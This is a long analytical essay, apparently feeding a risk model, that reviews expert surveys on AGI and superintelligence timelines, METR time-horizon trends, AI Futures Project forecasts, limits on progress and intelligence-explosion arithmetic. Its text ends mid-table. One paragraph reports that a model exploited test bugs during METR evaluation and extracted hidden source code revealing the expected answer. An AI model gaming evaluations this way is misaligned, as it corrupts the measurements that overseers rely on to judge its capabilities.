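| Group | Replies | HLMI 50% likely by | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
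| Attendees of AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 of the most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The 75% in the bottom row is high largely because attendees of the AGI conferences sent in 42% of the replies and gave a median of 90%. No other group's median was above 60%. Opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

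Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick "never" instead of naming a year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which few surveys do. Seven people ticked it when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and 28 did for a 90% chance. Ticking "never" at 90% means only that the respondent thinks the probability will never get that high, so someone who puts the chance at 85% would tick it too. Oddly, almost 18% of respondents chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in an earlier question, over four times as many as ticked "never" at 50%. Some of them may have answered carelessly.

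The question on superintelligence had no such box. A respondent who thought superintelligence impossible and one who expected it a century after HLMI would both have entered 0% for its arrival within 30 years of HLMI.

Two later surveys asked similar questions. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, the median respondent to that year's survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of HLMI. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about ASI, which it defined as a system that would considerably surpass the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 20.6% expected ASI in six to ten years and 12.7% in more than 25 years, while 5.9% thought it already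 existed. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% of the same poll's respondents thought ASI would require a breakthrough.

Four people in the Cybernews sample (3.9%) considered AGI unachievable, whereas 41% voted "never" in 2006. Progress since then has probably changed minds, but the questions also differed. The 2006 question was about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, which is a stricter standard than doing a wide range of intellectual work as well as a trained person.

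Some definitions of human-level AI come close to superintelligence. AI Impacts defines HLMI in its surveys as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's definition of the same term. A machine that far exceeded the AI Impacts standard would be an ASI even under the strict "all respects" definition.

### Recent forecasts of AGI

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. It published the latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The questions have barely changed,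 according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording can't explain much of the shift.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters, who have excelled at predicting other events. It last asked them about AGI in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

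The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only to cases in which the panel agrees before 2100. The last column below shows the experts' conditional probabilities multiplied by 80%.

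| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. The remaining 20% covers AGI that arrives after 2100, AGI that never arrives, and a panel that can't agree on whether it has arrived. The question doesn't separate these outcomes, which are very different for the creation step.

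Forecasters who bet or compete on the date tend to expect AGI sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found in early 2026 that prediction markets, like models based on trends in computing, had central estimates in the 2030s. One of the most quoted sources is Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises Metaculus's definition of AGI. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so an AI might do scientific research years before it qualified. An AI might also qualify without being able to do research, because the definition doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas. 80,000 Hours adds that Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI.

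### Combining two surveys

The panel gave the chance of AGI, and Müller and Bostrom asked how likely superintelligence is within 30 years of it. Multiplying the panel's 80% by the 75% from Müller and Bostrom's survey gives a rough estimate of 60% for both steps. Using the most cited researchers' 50% for the second step gives 40%, and using the 60% from the 2022 survey gives 48%.

No expert has given any of these products as an estimate. The two surveys were conducted more than a decade apart, with different respondents, and concern different machines. The panel's AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every office job, whereas HLMI only has to match a typical worker in most professions. The panel's AGI is closer to superintelligence, so the second probability should probably be higher than 75%.

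Multiplying medians can also give a result that few people in the group believe. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI at 90%, 80% and 20%, and the chance that superintelligence follows at 30%, 75% and 90%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 75%, which multiply to 60%. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives 27%, 60% and 18%, with a median of 27%.

The 60% figure also isn't a forecast for this century, because it includes cases such as AGI arriving in 2099 and superintelligence in 2129. For a forecast within the century, we can multiply the separate 60% chance of AGI by 2065 by the 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of AGI. This gives a 45% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2095, plus the chance that AGI arrives after 2065 and superintelligence follows quickly enough to meet that date. The original 60% isn't the chance that humans ever build superintelligence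 either, because it leaves out superintelligence that arrives more than 30 years after AGI or follows an AGI built in the next century.

Finally, the panel was forecasting its own future agreement, and its members might recognise AGI late or declare it too early. They also had to allow for wars and government restrictions that might stop AI from being built, whereas Müller and Bostrom told people to assume no major disruption when estimating when HLMI would arrive. It is therefore unclear whether the 60% is a forecast of what will happen or of what would happen if nobody intervened.

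### Why experts disagree

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses the panel's first forecasts. About half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts were of much slower progress than heads of AI companies imply when they warn that superintelligence is imminent.

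In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, much like other software, that people could switch off if it misbehaved. Others expected advanced AI to be more like an agent with drives of its own. Experts in the first group tended to want AGI sooner and knew less about AI safety research.

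Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce it. Safety researchers, who worried most about such a machine, also agreed most, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. This may be because they had thought more about the question, or because people who already expected powerful AI went into safety research. Field's data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them recruited through a single fellowship programme.

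*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom disagreed about the present state of the technology. For example, Roman Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

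If this is right, evidence about the speed of progress should narrow the dispute, at least among people who haven't taken a side. But the guests of one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts, and the language models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the guests' conclusions.

Experts' views also seem to vary with where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The company researchers may know more, since they see systems before anyone else. But their careers, and often their money, depend on rapid progress, and someone who thought it unlikely might not have taken the job.

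### Small changes in wording

AI Impacts asks experts two questions about human-level machines: when machines will be able to do every task, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and when every occupation could be automated. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close together.

| Answers collected | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
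|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, so the gap between the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" isn't due to a small sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap to the time businesses need to adopt the technology. That can't be the whole explanation if the question was when machines could do the jobs, and Portfolio reports that the people who ran the latest survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of things computers already do well when asked about "every task", but of nurses and plumbers when asked about "every occupation".

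A risk model's results depend heavily on which survey question the analyst uses. The same survey could supply either a 50% chance by 2042 or a 50% chance by 2098. With a constant annual hazard from the end of 2024, the earlier date implies about 3.8% a year and a 95% chance by the end of 2100, while the later date implies about 0.9% a year and a 51% chance by the end of 2100.

Some questions are less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that four versions of a question about extinction or similarly bad outcomes got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% on three versions and 10% on the other.

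The answer options can also distort the result. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* criticises a question in which panellists had to divide their expectations for 2030 among slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no option for "none of these". Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had to choose it anyway. Readers also spotted that the Institute had misinterpreted the answers as the probability that a scenario will happen, when the question asked for a forecast of how panellists would judge the outcome. The Institute corrected its report, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question has the same form, so its 80% shouldn't be read as the probability that a scenario will happen either.

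### Who answers

For its latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. The response rate was only 10%, so the result could be wrong if people with strong views about AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts also thinks it probably heard from too few researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less in the places it samples from. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, as the interviews suggest, a balanced sample might have given a date before 2042.

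A group's forecast can change even when nobody in it changes their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* makes this point and follows named individuals instead of groups. In 2025, for instance, three researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts for AGI to later dates, and in 2026 two of them moved theirs to earlier dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute can check for this because many of its panellists answer repeatedly. It asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. Among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so opinion had shifted, though not by much. Across the whole expert panel, the average probability of level 10 was 11%, which may give some indication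 of how likely they think something like superintelligence is by 2040. But an AI could have that much effect without being an ASI, and an ASI under tight control might have much less.

### The record so far

All of Michie's respondents who expected human-level machines within 20 years were wrong, as were most of those who expected them within 50. The 21 people surveyed at the 2009 AGI conference expected slower progress than occurred on their easiest question. They gave AI an even chance of passing a nine-year-old's exam by 2030, but language models could do that sort of schoolwork years earlier.

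Recent forecasts also seem to err towards caution. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 forecasters for four months of predictions and debate. 80,000 Hours reports that the 33 superforecasters who answered a question on AGI, using Metaculus's definition, gave a median probability of 25% by 2048. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave about 40% by 2047 (half of their 80%). The definitions differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the movement in other surveys has also been towards earlier dates. AI Impacts' date for HLMI has become earlier in every round since 2016. If forecasters had made full use of the evidence each time, their next revision should have been about as likely to move the date later.

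The panel's short-term forecasts can be tested more directly. In April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, which makes the measurement, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the published figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

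Part of this surprise came from the delay between building a model and publishing its score, and it was only one jump. Still, the surprise suggests that even well-informed people underestimate progress on benchmarks. It is less clear whether they also underestimate the chance of AGI, because an AI can score well on software tasks and still fail at most jobs. Anyone who adds a few years to every forecast because of Michie's poll, or subtracts a few because of METR's, assumes that forecasters will make the same errors on a much harder question.

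### Forecasts of something that has never happened

Nobody can check a forecast of superintelligence the way a weather forecaster can check forecasts of rain. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days can count how often it rained. But if superintelligence appeared in 2045, an expert who had given it a 20% chance by then might still have been reasonable.

A larger survey gives a more precise estimate of what AI researchers believe, but they may all be wrong for the same reason, because they have read many of the same papers and watched the same systems improve. In a random sample of 1,580 people, the margin of error for a percentage is about 2.5 points either way, and this covers only the difference between the sample's answers and those of AI researchers as a whole. The researchers are also experts on only part of the question, since training neural networks gives a person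 no special insight into whether parliaments will ban superintelligence or investors will keep paying for it.

Few of the AI researchers who answered the surveys now think human-level machines are impossible. When Müller and Bostrom asked about superintelligence, even their most sceptical group gave it a 50% chance within 30 years of HLMI. An analyst who puts the creation step at 1% disagrees with most of these people and needs a good argument. The surveys can't help much in choosing between 40% and 70%, because switching from one group of respondents to another can change the answer by that much. Barrett and Baum's advice to keep conflicting opinions separate therefore seems right. A model that uses the panel's 80% for AGI can report both 40%, based on the most cited researchers' answer, and 72%, based on the AGI conference attendees' answer.

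A better survey would ask the same people how likely humans are ever to build an ASI, with "never" as a possible answer, and then how likely it would be if no government intervened. None of these surveys asked both questions.

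## Measured progress and the limits on it

Besides using surveys of what people expect of AI, forecasters can measure what it already does, extend the trend, and ask what might interrupt it. They most often use the trend from METR, the nonprofit whose software measurements the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict.

### Time horizons

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI attempt each task several times, and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon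 is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, though people often misread it as how long the AI works. The AI usually finishes several times faster. The horizon also doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

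| Model | METR published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable, but the growth is far too large for that change to explain.

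The horizon's measured doubling time depends on the starting date. The original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. With the new tasks, METR (2026) got 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Estimates from the shorter periods describe the present better but use fewer models, so one unusual release can change them a lot.

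Part of the early growth may also have been easier than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in about 2023 and 2024. But that range can't explain the recent pace, because the rise from 110 minutes to 16 hours lies entirely beyond it. That rise took about eleven months, a doubling every three and a half months.

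METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks. To find the 50% point, it needs many tasks that the AI often fails, and it had few that were long enough. When an AI succeeds at most of the available tasks, the curve crosses 50% near or beyond the length of the longest ones, where a handful of results can shift the estimate by many hours. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

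Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

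*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

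### From sixteen hours to a working year

The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times as long. Seven doublings multiply the horizon by 128, so it has to double about seven times to reach a working year.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
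| 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | 17-fold | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | Mid-2028 |
| 131 days (METR, models since 2023) | 7-fold | Autumn 2028 |
| 7 months (METR's original trend) | 3.3-fold | Spring 2030 |

A stricter success rate gives later dates. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so it needs more than nine doublings to reach 2,000 hours. At four months per doubling, that would take until spring 2029.

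The trend might also steepen or level off. A capable person can work on a project of almost any length, so an AI that fully matched people might have no finite horizon, and the trend would have to steepen before then. METR tested a steepening curve on models released up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better. It also saw no sign of slowing, but a curve that later levels off looks exponential at first.

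People have already underestimated this trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes forecasting a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within two and a half months of the model she had started from.

An AI with a one-year horizon would not necessarily be superintelligent. It would succeed only half the time on tasks that one skilled professional can finish in a year. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the professionals it times are new to the project. The horizon in other fields can be far shorter. An AI that can do longer programming jobs also can't necessarily make discoveries that no programmer could make in any amount of time. A one-year horizon would matter most for its effect on AI research, since thousands of copies could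 each work on a year-long problem.

### Capability indexes and saturated benchmarks

Most tests of AI are useful for only a short time. When the research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Such a test is "saturated": a better model could hardly score higher, so forecasters need a harder one.

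The same announcement reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that models must solve without instructions. But Astra scored only 62.7% when the ARC Prize Foundation, which organises the test, ran it with standard software instead of software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing context. A benchmark score can therefore depend partly on the software used to run the model.

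Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale so that harder benchmarks can still measure progress after models saturate the easier ones. Its statistical method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so a high score on a hard test counts for more than one on an easy test.

The index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, on Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Five points have corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. By that rule, the time horizon would double about every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and about every 3.7 months at 16.4. These doubling times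 agree well with METR's recent trend, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the five-point rule comes from the same models.

METR found that Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Nobody knows what score a superintelligence would get. The index has no natural upper limit, and it covers only the kinds of work that benchmarks test. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the index, on real tasks from the institute's work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

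### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses such trends to forecast dates. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The group's later model first estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

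The model's main quantity is effective compute, computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The forecasters choose the time horizon they think an automated coder needs, use METR's data to estimate how much effective compute that horizon requires, and project when a company will have that much. They then model how automation changes the speed of further research.

The choice of horizon makes a big difference to the forecast. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his estimated doubling time of four months. Together with faster doubling and new data, it moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

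Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In August they therefore added a method, which they prefer. It takes the speedup AI gives a company's programmers, subtracts 1 to get the part due to AI, and projects that part forward from how fast it doubles. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra part is 0.5, and two doublings bring the speedup to 3.

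By November the forecasts had changed again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

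Their biggest reason was a METR finding, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When they kept only the model's simulations that matched that speedup, the median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

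The forecasters' model needs repair because the latest observation had less than a 4% chance under it, and they say they don't yet know what went wrong. Their new dates also rely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The wider community of people worried about extreme AI risks still mostly thinks those risks are a few years away, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

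In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numerical predictions for 2025 in the group's older scenario with what happened. They found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary analysis with more data in July 2026 raised that figure to about 75%. The scenario was too fast, but much closer to what happened than most expert forecasts of the time. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. These dates don't account for slower growth in computing power and staff or for extra help from AI.

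### Benchmarks and real work

Naam, a critic of these forecasts, thinks they measure the wrong thing. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own research, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

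Going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours takes almost 13 doublings. Starting in October 2026, they would finish in early 2031 if each took four months, and in spring 2034 if each took seven. Naam expects it to take even longer, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks seem to support the forecasters more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that AI agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, they went from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. All such comparisons are rough, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

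Both findings can be true, because success falls only gradually as tasks get longer. AI can become much better at occasionally finishing a long job while its record on short jobs barely improves. That record matters more to someone who wants to replace an employee, but occasional success on long jobs may be enough for research, where a person can throw away the failures and keep one success.

### What could slow or stop progress

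The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, considers three paths plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI accelerates AI research.

Chips are the most obvious shortage. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all the advanced processors that AI needs, and three companies make most of the fast memory used with them. A new factory takes years to build. Still, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 developers could do a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. A war over Taiwan could delay AI by years, but countries would rebuild the factories elsewhere.

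Electricity shortages are more local than global. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030, a little under 3%. But a developer needs a lot of power at one site, and connecting the site to the grid can take longer than constructing the building. Some developers install their own gas turbines instead. These power constraints add delay and expense, but they don't seem likely to stop AI development for good.

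Computing can't keep growing at its current rate, however. If the computing power behind the largest models quadrupled every year, it would grow a millionfold in ten years, and no plausible expansion of factories and power stations could keep up. Once growth slowed, progress would depend more on better algorithms and more efficient chips. Slower growth in computing would lower the annual hazard of ASI, but it would rule ASI out only if ASI needs more computing than any economy could supply.

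Better algorithms have already contributed a lot to AI progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. It also saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would be serious obstacles over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

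Training data is a more complicated problem. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. A computer can check a program or a proof, so the supply of practice in programming and mathematics is almost unlimited. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

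Of these obstacles, this one seems the most capable of preventing superintelligence with present methods. AI might keep improving at every task a machine can grade but stay mediocre at politics, strategy or scientific taste, and so fall short of superintelligence. The limit would be permanent only if skill at gradable tasks didn't carry over to the others and nobody found another way to teach judgment.

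Running AI has become expensive. At OpenAI's public prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. iXBT reports 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per researcher per day. If the two figures describe the same typical researcher, an agent workday costs about $420, and a working year of 250 costs about $105,000, close to a skilled employee's salary in a rich country. When an agent succeeds, it also does more in a day than a person. These costs slow the spread of AI and favour rich companies, but a developer that wanted a single ASI could pay far more.

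Unreliability limits long projects most. Suppose a 2,000-hour project consists of 125 stages of 16 hours each, and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. To complete the project half the time, an AI must succeed at each stage 99.4% of the time, whereas Mythos Preview succeeds at tasks of that length about 50% of the time. An AI that detects and corrects its mistakes can complete the project with a much lower success rate per stage. If AI systems never learned to do this dependably, unreliability could stop them well short of superintelligence, but the growth of time horizons so far suggests that they are learning.

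### Claims that progress has stalled

Yann LeCun has long argued that large language models can't reach human-level intelligence, partly because their errors compound. If each token has a small chance *e* of sending an answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.1% and *n* is 10,000, that chance is less than 1 in 20,000. Models now finish programming jobs that require long chains of steps, so either *e* is tiny or, more likely, they recover from many of their errors.

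LeCun thinks more broadly that AI needs to learn how the physical world behaves, and that predicting text won't teach it this. The results so far don't refute him, because no language model matches people in every area. But he thinks other designs could reach human level, so if he is right, ASI comes later and from a different design.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". This was wrong as a forecast of AI's abilities, because time horizons have since grown from minutes to many hours. His complaint that such systems are unreliable has held up better. In October, OpenAI's agents still succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs its models for users.

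Reports in late 2024 that bigger models were bringing smaller gains turned out to be partly right. OpenAI has since published a measure of how well its models predict text after their first stage of training. It barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. Results from the first stage began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text.

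Ord also has a more general reason to expect a slowdown. Companies began with very little reinforcement learning and could multiply it quickly at low cost. Once it takes up a large share of their computing, each further multiplication becomes expensive. He expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027, so the rapid gains of 2026 don't contradict his forecast. If he is right, Epoch AI's index should then rise by clearly less than 14 points a year, even while developers keep adding computing power.

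## Whether AI can speed up its own development

In ASI-PATH and most other models of an ASI catastrophe, an AI becomes superintelligent by improving itself. Thorstad doubts that this could go on for long, because good ideas become harder to find. Whether he is right depends on how quickly they do, which economists have tried to estimate, and on how good AI is at AI research.

Better chips need factories that take years to build, but a company can use better software almost immediately. Most researchers therefore ask whether software alone could set off rapid self-improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's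 chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

### The returns equation

If AI did all the research at a company, the company's workforce would suddenly be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. The computers could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI as good as a human expert needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

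From then on, every improvement in software makes the AI workforce larger or more capable, but the easy improvements run out, so the next one takes more work. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, measure the balance between these two effects with *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software has "doubled" when its improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

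To double the software, researchers must multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But the previous doubling has also doubled the workforce, which halves the time the work takes. Therefore

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/*r* − 1).

Each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before if *r* is 2, so progress accelerates, and twice as long if *r* is 0.5, so progress slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that *r* stays constant.

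| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 341 years |
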